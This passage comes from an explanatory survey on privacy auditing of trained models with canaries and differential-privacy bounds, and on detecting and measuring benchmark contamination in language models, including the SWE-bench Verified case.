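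1. Prepare *m* canaries and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score each canary, for example by how much training lowered the model's loss on it.
4. Guess that the canaries with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were not. Make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

Because coin flips decide which canaries are included, the included and excluded canaries differ only by chance. This avoids the mismatched dates and styles that spoiled many tests of membership inference. But the guesses are harder to analyze statistically because they all rely on the same model and so are not independent. Earlier researchers who attacked many examples at once had to assume independence.

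Steinke and colleagues proved that the shared model does not invalidate the audit. If training satisfies differential privacy with δ at zero, someone who has seen the model and knows every coin flip but one can guess that one correctly with a probability of at most *e*ᵋ/(*e*ᵋ + 1). The number of correct guesses therefore tends to be no higher than the number of heads from flipping a coin once per guess, if the coin lands heads with that probability. When δ is positive, the bound needs a correction, which can be large.

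Suppose an auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the estimate of ε is ln 9, or about 2.2. But the auditor may have been lucky. A coin that lands heads 83.6% of the time has a 5% chance of giving 90 or more heads in 100 tosses, so the auditor can be 95% confident only that ε is at least ln(0.836/0.164), or about 1.6. With 900 correct guesses out of 1,000, the bound rises to about 2.0. The number of guesses also limits how high the bound can go. With 100 guesses, even a perfect score shows only that ε is at least 3.5, although the model may have revealed everything.

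Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 canaries. These were white-box audits, in which the auditor sees every training step and can insert artificial gradients as canaries. For proven ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they obtained lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At an ε of 8, the canaries lowered accuracy from 78% to 76%.

In a black-box audit, the auditor can only add examples to the data and examine the final model. The bounds were weaker in this setting, and adding canaries helped only up to a point. Chance dominated the result when there were too few, and Steinke and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the capacity to memorize them all when there were too many. *UniAud* (2025) warns that black-box audits that use one training run may understate the real risk, partly for this reason, but outside auditors often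 have only black-box access.

### Leaks that a single run can miss

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, show why the bounds can be too low even with the best possible canaries and guesses. They describe three simple procedures that have no differential privacy but can look almost private in a one-run audit.

The first procedure picks one person at random and publishes that person's record. The auditor learns the result of one coin flip and has to guess the rest blindly, so accuracy approaches 50% as the number of guesses grows. Another procedure publishes the entire dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, a single run will almost certainly reveal nothing, and the auditor's expected accuracy is 50.5%.

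In the third example, everyone contributes a 0 or a 1, and the procedure publishes only whether the total is odd or even. Someone who knows all the other contributions can work out the missing one exactly, and differential privacy has to protect against that person. But if an auditor sets every contribution by coin flip and must then guess them without seeing the flips, the guesses are no better than chance. Keinan and colleagues call this problem interference and find that it is the main obstacle to auditing DP-SGD in one run.

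A one-run audit measures how well training protects an average example in a typical run, while the guarantee of differential privacy covers every example in every run. The difference could be large for people with unusual records, which a model is most likely to memorize.

### Using more of the evidence

Some of the shortfall came from the statistics. In an idealized example with 100,000 canaries and Gaussian noise, Steinke and colleagues had found that their method could show only that ε was at least 2.7, although the true value was 4.4. The bound was loose because their proof had to cover every procedure that satisfies the guarantee, including contrived ones that fail for many people at once.

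*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treated the coin flips as messages sent through a noisy channel and obtained tighter bounds, but Xiang and colleagues note that these hold only if the guesses are independent. Their own method does not require independence. It describes privacy with a curve that gives the lowest possible false-negative rate at every false-positive rate, instead of a single pair of ε and δ. It also accounts for the auditor selecting the most confident guesses. They report bounds that match the true values for several standard procedures.

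*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) uses the scores themselves instead of converting them into yes-or-no guesses, which discard how far each canary's score was from the dividing line. In a white-box audit of DP-SGD, a canary's score is the sum, over all training steps, of how far the noisy update moved in that canary's direction. A sum of many small random terms is approximately Gaussian, so the scores form two bell curves, one for included canaries and one for excluded ones.

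If training takes *T* steps and includes each example in a step with probability *q*, the centres of the two curves are √*T* × *q* × *C* apart after each sum is divided by √*T*. With 2,500 steps, a probability of 8.19% and a clipping limit *C* of 1, they are about 4.1 apart. The noise in that experiment had a standard deviation of 2.6, so the curves overlap but can easily be told apart. The auditor estimates the centre and width of each curve, allows for sampling error, and reports the smallest ε consistent with the scores.

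Agrawal and colleagues compared this method with the original and with a 2024 method by Mahloujifar and colleagues, in which the auditor guesses which canary in each pair was in the training data. They also planted three errors in DP-SGD. The developer claimed an ε of 8 in every case.

| Implementation | True ε | Original method | Paired guesses | Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
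| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps without more noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit exposes an error only if its lower bound on ε exceeds 8. The Gaussian method detected all three errors and the paired guesses detected two. The original method detected none, even in software whose true ε was 22.

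The new bound holds only if the scores are Gaussian, whereas the older bounds hold for any distribution. The scores were Gaussian in these tests, and the planted errors changed the centres and widths of the curves but not their shape. An error that distorted the shape could make the reported bound invalid. The method also requires access to the training process, so it is more useful to a developer checking its own software than to an outsider.

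### What makes a good canary

Audit practice developed largely without memorization theory. Carlini and colleagues published the exposure test before Feldman published his theory. The one-run bound came from research on differential privacy and generalization, and the Gaussian audit relies on the central limit theorem. Auditors usually chose random or mislabeled examples as canaries because these were simple to make and gave a strong signal. Feldman's theory helps explain why mislabeled canaries give a strong signal, since a model can fit them only by memorizing them.

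An optimization program can improve on such choices by designing the canaries itself. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) treated every pixel of the canary images as adjustable and calculated how changing it would affect the audit after training. The resulting canaries more than doubled the lower bounds in some black-box audits and also worked on larger models than the one used to design them. But the method retrains a model after every round of changes, which uses up much of the computation saved by auditing in one run.

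Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, drew directly on the study of memorization. They cite Feldman and Zhang's work on influence. A canary should have a large influence on its own score and little influence on the scores of other canaries. Their program therefore looks for training examples with a high ratio of

influence on itself / largest influence from another canary.

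Two nearly identical privacy notices would make poor canaries, because a model trained on either one predicts both well, so the auditor cannot tell which one it was trained on. Meeus and colleagues used almost the same ratio to find near-copies in training data. Dagréou and colleagues estimate the influences from a trained model's derivatives, then adjust the selected images so that the network represents them as differently as possible. On three datasets of small images, this method gave higher estimates of leakage than earlier methods for designing canaries and used as little as a hundredth of the computation.

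The right canary also depends on whose risk the auditor wants to measure. Carlini and colleagues recommended using text unlike the rest of the data to estimate the worst case, and text similar to it to estimate an average case. An audit that uses only typical examples may reassure most people but miss the risk to the few whose records are rare.

### Canaries for a model fine-tuned on email

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, looked for canaries between these extremes. They asked the language model Gemma 3 12B to write plausible internal emails for an American energy company around the year 2000. They varied the temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely when it is raised. At 0.8, the model wrote fluent messages about propane deliveries, while at 2 the emails began normally and then broke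 down into fragments of several languages.

For each type of canary, the researchers made 6,000 texts and randomly chose 3,000 to add to the training data, keeping the other 3,000 as controls. They then fine-tuned Gemma on the Enron emails by training a small adapter. In the main experiments, each included canary appeared ten times.

Membership inference, which compared each canary's probability before and after fine-tuning, worked best on high-temperature canaries. At the highest temperatures, it separated members from controls perfectly. In an extraction test, the model had to produce the last ten tokens of a 60-token passage, and canaries with temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5 worked best. Text was again easier to extract when the model already assigned it a high probability.

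Mitchell and colleagues found that the most memorable canary also depended on how many weights fine-tuning could adjust, using the smaller Gemma 3 1B. With the smallest adapter, of rank 4, canaries with temperatures of 0.8 to 1 were easiest to detect. The best temperature rose to 1.5 at rank 16 and 2 at rank 64. When the researchers adjusted all the weights, the model memorized even random tokens so well that the test reached its maximum. Gemma's vocabulary has about 260,000 tokens, so 60 random ones contain more than 1,000 bits, far more than a normal email of the same length. The pattern is consistent with limited capacity, but the researchers found the best temperatures by experiment rather than deriving them from a theory of memorization.

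A poorly chosen canary can make unsafe training look safe. In another test, Mitchell and colleagues trained the small model using DP-SGD, with one copy of each canary and so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless. They counted leakage as concerning if an attack could find more than 75% of members at a false-positive rate of 25%. Their synthetic canaries exceeded that threshold, but random tokens, templates filled with invented personal details, and real held-out emails did not. This is a reason to doubt that the tiny amount of noise in the 2018 experiment protected the data as well as the exposure scores suggested, although the two studies used very different models.

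### Auditing synthetic data through a second model

Some organizations keep a fine-tuned model private and release only text it generates, hoping this synthetic data will not identify anyone. Earlier audits looked for generated texts that resembled a canary, or counted how often pairs of the canary's neighbouring tokens appeared. But a canary may slightly change the frequency of many words and topics without any recognizable part of it appearing in the output.

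Mitchell and colleagues therefore generated 100,000 emails with the fine-tuned model and trained a second copy of Gemma 3 12B on them. This second model was not trained on the canaries themselves, so if its probabilities, relative to those of the original Gemma, were higher for the included canaries than for the controls, information about the included canaries must have passed through the synthetic emails.

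For canaries with a temperature of 2 that had appeared ten times, the second model identified 32.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the earlier method based on pairs of tokens identified 1.5%, barely better than chance. The second model could also complete some of the canaries. Releasing only the synthetic emails still gave considerably more protection than releasing the fine-tuned model.

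Much of the difference came from repetition. When the canaries had appeared only three times, the second model identified 2.4% of them at the same false-positive rate. The stronger result is therefore more relevant to a secret that recurs in a company's emails than to one that appears once.

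## How can one detect that a benchmark was in the training data?

If a model's training data is open, a tester can search it for the benchmark's questions. Otherwise, the tester has to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. An auditor who plants canaries can hold some back at random for comparison, but a tester can't do this with a public benchmark, because all of its questions are already online.

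### Searching the training data

The standard method searches the training data for n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens) from the benchmark. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule, which treats a test question as suspicious if eight-word runs that also occur in the training data make up more than 80% of it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit of Llama 2 that found significant contamination in more than 16% of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects.

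An overlap does not always mean that the questions leaked. The reading test SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a search will find long overlaps even in training data that contains none of its questions. The search can also miss reworded or translated questions. Copies of a new benchmark soon appear in code repositories, forums and other datasets, so developers struggle to exclude them all.

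Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, so they have to trust the developer. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, note that developers' filters have failed because of software bugs and have often covered only a few benchmarks.

Some benchmark authors add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to their files. Developers can then discard any document that contains it, and testers can check whether a model can reproduce it. A model that does so was almost certainly trained on a document containing the string, but that document may not have included the questions.

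### The order test

Oren and colleagues designed a test that needs no access to the training data and has a known false-positive rate. Benchmark authors usually publish the questions in a file, in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file should not systematically give it a higher probability than other orders. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, and will then give the published order a higher probability.

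The tester joins the questions into one long text, calculates its probability under the model, and repeats the calculation after shuffling the questions. With *m* shuffles,

*p̂* = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (*m* + 1).

Suppose the tester makes 99 shuffles. If none is more probable than the published order, *p̂* is 1/100, or 0.01. If four are, *p̂* is 0.05. It can't be lower than 0.01, however much more probability the model assigns to the published order than to the shuffles.

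The calculation is the same as in the conformal test, but the controls match better. Each shuffle contains exactly the same questions, so it cannot differ from the published version in date, style or difficulty, as the controls in many membership tests did. If the benchmark's creators shuffled the questions before publishing them, the published order is itself random and works like an unintended canary. A model that never saw that order has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking it first among 100 orders, however much the model knows about the subject.

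Reaching very small *p*-values this way takes too many shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the benchmark into groups of neighbouring questions, such as 50 groups of 20. Within each group, they compare the log-probability of the published order with the average for shuffled versions. They then use a *t*-test to check whether the average difference across groups is above zero. The published order now only has to be more probable than the average shuffle, rather than more probable than nearly every shuffle. The guarantee becomes approximate because it relies on having enough groups and on the questions being independent.

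To see how many copies of a benchmark must be in the training data for the test to detect it, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks, most with about 1,000 questions. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. For one that appeared ten times, the grouped version gave a *p*-value of about 2 in 100 billion. The simple version would have needed some 50 billion shuffles to reach a value that low. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

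They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest *p*-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions. Because they ran about 30 tests, this result is only borderline.

### What the order test requires

The guarantee fails if the published order is not arbitrary. If a file numbers its questions or puts similar ones together, a model that never saw it may still assign a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones. Oren and colleagues checked for this with models that could not have seen the benchmarks, including BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers. The test flagged either BioMedLM or GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, on 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files. These must have been false positives, so the researchers excluded those files.

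The same problem may affect *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every 7-billion-parameter model it examined except the base version of Gemma. One of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph, and even a model that was not trained on it might assign a higher probability to an order that keeps those questions together.

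The test also requires the model's probabilities, which commercial providers increasingly withhold, according to *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026). It works only if the model saw the questions in their published order. Developers usually shuffle the examples when they fine-tune a model, so the test could miss a model that was heavily fine-tuned on a benchmark.

### Detectors without a guarantee

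Other detectors need less exposure or less access, but none has a guaranteed false-positive rate.

Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens in a text, such as the lowest 20%. An unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and training on the text should raise those probabilities. But simple or formulaic text contains few unlikely words whether or not the model trained on it. Lau and colleagues tested 11 open models on datasets from the models' training data and on newer datasets. Min-K% had an AUC of only 0.60, about the same as the plain loss.

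Another method is to give the model the first half of a test item and see whether it completes the rest. This is an extraction test, so it misses weakly memorized text and can flag predictable text. Lau and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.73 for a version that gave partial credit, but it produced higher scores only for repetitive material such as computer code.

A tester can also reword the questions and treat a large drop in accuracy as a sign of memorization. However, rewording can make a question harder or less clear, which would lower accuracy even for a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark. The test can also miss contamination when a model has learned the answers well enough to recognize the reworded questions, because its accuracy then stays high.

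A more recent method, CoDeC, places other items from the same dataset before the item being tested. These examples usually help a model predict an unseen item because they show the format and vocabulary. If the model has already learned the dataset, they help less or even make the prediction worse. CoDeC had an AUC of 0.96 in Lau and colleagues' comparison, and their own version, which needs only the model's output, not its probabilities, reached 0.95. These figures may be too high because the unseen datasets were newer than the training data, and such differences in date have distorted the results of earlier membership tests.

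Lau and colleagues also tried their method on five commercial models and could not draw firm conclusions. Two Claude models usually replied as chatbots instead of continuing the text. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that were probably in the training data scored about the same as material from 2026. The method counts how often the added examples change a prediction from wrong to right or the reverse. Strong models already predict most tokens of familiar text correctly, so there are few changes to count.

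*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two other detectors on models whose training data was at least partly documented. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. CoDeC gave similar scores to the training and test portions of a dataset, even when the model had seen only one of them.

The other two detectors use dataset inference, which combines weak signs of membership from many texts and compares the total with that for unseen texts. When the unseen texts came from the same source, 28 of 32 results were correct. But the method also flagged the training questions of MMLU and the reading test DROP as seen by OLMo 2 models, which had not trained on them. The likely reason is that the benchmarks' test questions, which served as the unseen texts, differ from the training questions in style or difficulty.

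The remaining detector uses a language model to generate the unseen texts. When trained on only 2,000 examples, that model produced such poor imitations that a classifier could usually distinguish them from real text without using the audited model. Training the generator on nearly the full dataset raised the number of correct results from 12 to 23 out of 32, but benchmarks are rarely large enough for this. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open documentation of the training data is still the most reliable evidence.

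### Why reasoning models are harder to test

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers often fine-tune them on worked solutions from a stronger model and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. A tester usually has a benchmark's questions and final answers but not the worked solutions that the model may have trained on, so most detectors have to score the model's own responses.

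*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contaminated models with a random half of the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, then tested whether ten detectors could distinguish that half from the other.

They did this at two stages. In one experiment, they added the questions and worked solutions while fine-tuning an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to reason, and then trained it on other questions with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. In the other, they took four models that could already reason and fine-tuned them on the benchmark questions and solutions as a final step. The table shows the average AUC of four of the detectors.

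| Detector | Ordinary model, after contamination | Same model, after reinforcement learning | Reasoning models, contaminated last |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Loss | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Min-K% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Verbatim completion | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Five of the ten detectors performed close to chance even before reinforcement learning. After 156 steps of reinforcement learning, the detectors based on loss and Min-K% also performed close to chance. Developers use far more steps for advanced models.

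The model's benchmark scores stayed well above those of a clean model, so it had not simply forgotten the questions. Further fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination. Wang and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much unusual responses can influence an update. Correct answers to unseen questions vary more, so clipping affects them more, and the model's confidence on unseen questions catches up with its confidence on the ones it trained on. Their mathematical argument uses a simplified setting, but an experiment supports it. Reinforcement learning lowered the AUC of the loss detector by 0.14 with clipping and by only 0.02 without it.

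In the models that could already reason, contamination raised confidence by similar amounts on both halves of a benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned how to solve that kind of problem instead of memorizing particular solutions. If so, comparing the two halves can detect little of the effect, even though training on the test questions raised the benchmark score.

A developer could also use the benchmark questions in reinforcement learning itself. This stage rewards correct answers and does not train the model to reproduce a fixed text, so it need not leave the low loss that most detectors look for. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, propose a detector for this case called Self-Critique:

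1. Ask the model to solve the problem, always taking the most probable token.
2. Show the model its solution and ask for a different one.
3. At every token of both solutions, calculate the entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about the next token.
4. Compare the two sequences of entropies. High similarity suggests contamination.

The reasoning is that reinforcement learning makes a model settle on one successful approach to a problem, so the model has difficulty using a different one when asked.

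To test Self-Critique, Tao and colleagues built a benchmark called RL-MIA. They added half of the 30 problems from each of two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, to a large set of problems for reinforcement learning, and kept the other half as controls. They also used two kinds of logic puzzle. Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another, while detectors based on probability ranged from 0.42 to 0.53.

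An AUC of 0.70 is far too weak to support a claim that a particular problem was in the training data. The AIME results are also imprecise. With 15 problems in each group, the AUC of 0.72 that Tao and colleagues report has a standard error of about 0.09.

### Translated questions

Translation can hide contamination from both overlap searches and behavioural tests. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small models on English training data plus Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions. All four then scored higher on the original English test, but a refined version of Min-K% detected the exposure no better than chance.

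They also tried a test that shuffles the answer options, hides a wrong one and asks the model to fill it in. A model that gives the option's original position may have memorized the published question. Only one of the four models showed a strong effect, giving the original position up to 64% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Another reached 32% after training on a tenth of the translated questions, but fell far below chance after training on more of them.

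Abbas and colleagues suggest asking each question in English, Arabic and French and counting how often the model chooses the same answer in all three. For one model, this share rose from 27% when it was trained without the translated questions to 85% when it was trained on all of them. For the model whose English score improved most, the share rose only from 24% to 31%. A model that knows the subject will also answer consistently, so the researchers do not present the measure as proof of contamination. The models trained on more translated questions were also trained on more text in total, which may explain part of their improvement.

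### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark it had released in August 2024, and recommended that other developers do the same. The benchmark has 500 tasks based on real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and its solution has to pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons for the decision.

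The first signs came when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this setting in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the official solution and 15 turns to draw out details. Another model graded how much task-specific information each reply contained, and there was a further check for cases in which GPT-5 had revealed too much. People reviewed the strongest examples before OpenAI published them.

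All three models reproduced details of official solutions or task descriptions. Given part of a bug report, GPT-5.2 produced the exact lines of the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, along with the four lines of code that the fix removed. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and returned details of the bug report and the complete fix, including line numbers. A skilled programmer might write the same short fix independently, but could not work out the line numbers from a task ID.

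The evidence is strong for these examples, but OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks the models could recall. The evidence also does not show that the models trained on the benchmark file itself. They could have learned the answers from the projects' own public code, which contains the repairs, and the benchmark's identification numbers match those of the original code changes. Either source could give a model an unfair advantage on the benchmark.

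The other reason was that many tasks were faulty. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. The two problems make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that requires details missing from the task description.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The same questioning had revealed much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete repair word for word. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after finding that about 30% of its tasks were also faulty.

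## How much does contamination raise a test score?

OpenAI showed that three models could recall solutions to some SWE-bench Verified tasks, but not how many points this recall added to their scores. The amount added, or inflation, is a counterfactual difference:

inflation = score of the actual model − score of the same model trained without the test items.

This is the comparison behind counterfactual memorization, applied to a whole benchmark instead of one document.

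Suppose 30% of a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. The model answers 90% of those correctly and 60% of the others, so its reported score is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%. If it would have answered 60% of the seen questions correctly without training on them, its score without contamination would be 60%, and contamination inflated the score by 9 points. A tester who knows which questions the model saw can measure its accuracy on both groups, but not how accurate it would have been on the seen questions without training on them. Methods for estimating inflation differ mainly in how they estimate that accuracy.

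### Scoring only the clean questions

The simplest way to measure the effect is to drop the contaminated questions and compare scores. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) defines a model's "estimated performance gain" as its score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean part. Meta used this measure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, as contaminated but found almost no gain. For the commonsense tests PiQA and HellaSwag, both the contaminated share and the estimated gain were high.

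In the example, this method gives the right answer, 60%, but only because the seen and unseen questions were equally hard. If the seen questions were harder, and the model would have answered only 40% of them correctly without training on them, its true score is 54%. The corrected score is still 60%, so the correction removes only 9 of the 15 points of inflation. If the seen questions were easier, and the model would have answered 85% of them correctly anyway, its true score is 67.5%, and the corrected 60% is further from the true score than the original 69%. Seen questions may often be easier in programming tests. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that easier problems from the CodeForces competition site were more likely to have an equivalent in a model's training data.

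*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors with the *Hubble* models, which come in pairs. One model in each pair trained on copies of test questions and its twin did not, so the twin provides the uncontaminated score. The researchers drew sets of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of which the contaminated model had seen 64 or 256 times, and estimated the twin's score from the contaminated model's answers. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

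| Method | Seen questions random | Seen questions easy | Seen questions hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Give less weight to questions the model has probably memorized | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Replace every result with a prediction based on another model | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combine the two, replacing mainly results on memorized questions | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

When the contaminated questions were hard, the uncorrected score was almost 30 points too high, which is the most that contaminating 30% of a test can add. When the model had seen each contaminated question only once, the uncorrected score was off by 1.8 points, and the corrections helped little. No correction method was best in every case.

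Wei and colleagues propose that developers add randomly chosen test questions to the training data to help estimate which questions a model has memorized. About ten added questions were enough to calibrate a simple membership score, but predicting how the model would have answered if it had not seen the questions in training took several hundred. The experiments covered only exact copies of test questions.

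*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) marks leaked questions wrong instead of dropping them. In the invented example, this would give 42%, far below the true 60%. The study let four models keep writing after they had answered a test question. If a model then wrote out another question in full with its answer, that question counted as leaked. Marking leaked questions wrong lowered ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average score over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points.

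These drops do not reliably measure how much contamination inflated the scores. ERNIE recited 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and the adjustment cut its score from 91.2% to 17.2%. The 17.2% comes entirely from the 19.9% of problems it did not recite, so it solved about 86% of those. Scoring only those problems would put the inflation at about 5 points instead of 74. But a model that can recite four-fifths of a test has probably trained on the rest too, so even the 86% may be inflated.

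### Storing an answer and using it

A model can also memorize test answers without scoring higher because of them. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) measured the two effects separately in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They pretrained it on Wikipedia and labelled examples from a classification task, including a random part of the test set. Memorization was how much more often the model filled in the right label for seen test items than for unseen ones. They then fine-tuned the model on the task and measured the difference in accuracy between seen and unseen items, which they called exploitation.

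With 200 copies of a test of sentence sentiment, memorization reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. In another run, with 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorization was 15 points but exploitation was less than one point. When the contamination came early in training, exploitation was higher than memorization, so testing whether the model can reproduce its stored labels can miss some of what it learned.

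The difference between storing an answer and using it is larger when a model has to write out a solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text with up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. With a single copy, almost all the models reached a lower loss on the solutions than the researchers estimated a clean model could reach with unlimited compute. Yet the share of problems solved barely changed with ten copies or fewer, and jumped at around 100. On a multiple-choice test, the right option only has to become more probable than the others, but a written solution can fail at any of hundreds of tokens. For the same reason, sampling at a temperature of 1 instead of always taking the most probable token cut the scores of heavily contaminated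 models by a factor of up to 40.

When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero, the same as for uncontaminated models. Contamination therefore accounted for nearly all of the contaminated models' original scores. Models this small could not otherwise solve such problems, so the experiment does not show how contamination affects a model that already has some skill.

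### How later training washes out the effect

How much contamination raises a score depends on more than the number of copies of a question in the training data. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into training data and held out 10,000 others for comparison. They first trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount that the "Chinchilla" scaling law recommends for a given compute budget. A model with 1.6 billion parameters correctly answered 52% of the held-out questions, 68% of those that appeared four times in its training data, 82% of those that appeared 12 times and 95% of those that appeared 144 times.

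More training data reduced the effect. For a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies added 18 points when the model trained on twice the recommended amount of data, but had no detectable effect at 15 times the recommended amount. In another run, the researchers inserted all the copies early, then trained the model on a further five times the recommended amount, all of it fresh text. Afterward, the model did no better even on questions it had seen 144 times. Some of the effect remained when the later text repeated the same 100 million tokens, so the forgetting depended on new data.

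A larger model, OLMo-7B, gained 17 points on average after training on four copies of four benchmarks, then lost 87% of that gain during the first 13% of its remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* also found that the effect faded with further training. A statistically significant difference remained for questions the model had seen 144 times, but the researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed slightly in difficulty.

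Bordt and colleagues attribute part of the forgetting to weight decay. Each training step multiplies the weights by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. The direct contribution of an early update therefore shrinks by the product of these factors over all later steps. In their experiments, models forgot faster than this product predicts. They apply the formula to published training settings and estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and OLMo-7B the first 40%. These estimates are extrapolations, and they don't cover questions that appear late in training.

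Contamination late in training can raise scores substantially. In their experiments on reasoning models, Wang and colleagues added three copies of six benchmarks to 10,000 clean fine-tuning examples. The resulting model averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. On one of the mathematics benchmarks, the contaminated model scored 44.5%, while a model fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples scored 37.5%.

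### What fine-tuning brings back

Most developers fine-tune a model after pretraining, which may revive a contamination effect that had faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) took four publicly released models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion, and trained two copies of each on 25 billion more tokens. Within the first 2 billion tokens, one copy of each model was also trained five times on the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The contaminated copies' scores rose sharply at first, but by the end of this training both copies scored about the same.

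The researchers then trained both copies on each benchmark's clean training questions, using either supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions or the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The contaminated copies moved ahead again, by more than 2 points in all but one of the reported comparisons and by up to 4. Supervised fine-tuning usually widened the gap more than GRPO did.

Each of these gaps is small compared with the uncertainty. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so if two models each solve half of them, the researchers' formula gives a 95% margin of nearly 4 points on the difference between their scores. That margin doesn't include random variation between training runs. The evidence for a revival is that nearly all the gaps are in the same direction.

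Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on related benchmarks that they had not inserted into the training data, GSMPlus for arithmetic and HumanEval for programming. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had almost no advantage on these benchmarks, so their gains on GSM8K and MBPP do not seem to reflect any improvement in ability. After GRPO, the contaminated models did have an advantage on the related benchmarks, though a smaller one than on GSM8K and MBPP. This suggests that they had learned something general from the leaked questions.

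Fine-tuning can also erase memorized answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training problems, loss on the test solutions fell for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set but rose for those that had seen more. Loss on altered problems usually fell, so the heavily contaminated models were learning the task while forgetting the memorized solutions.

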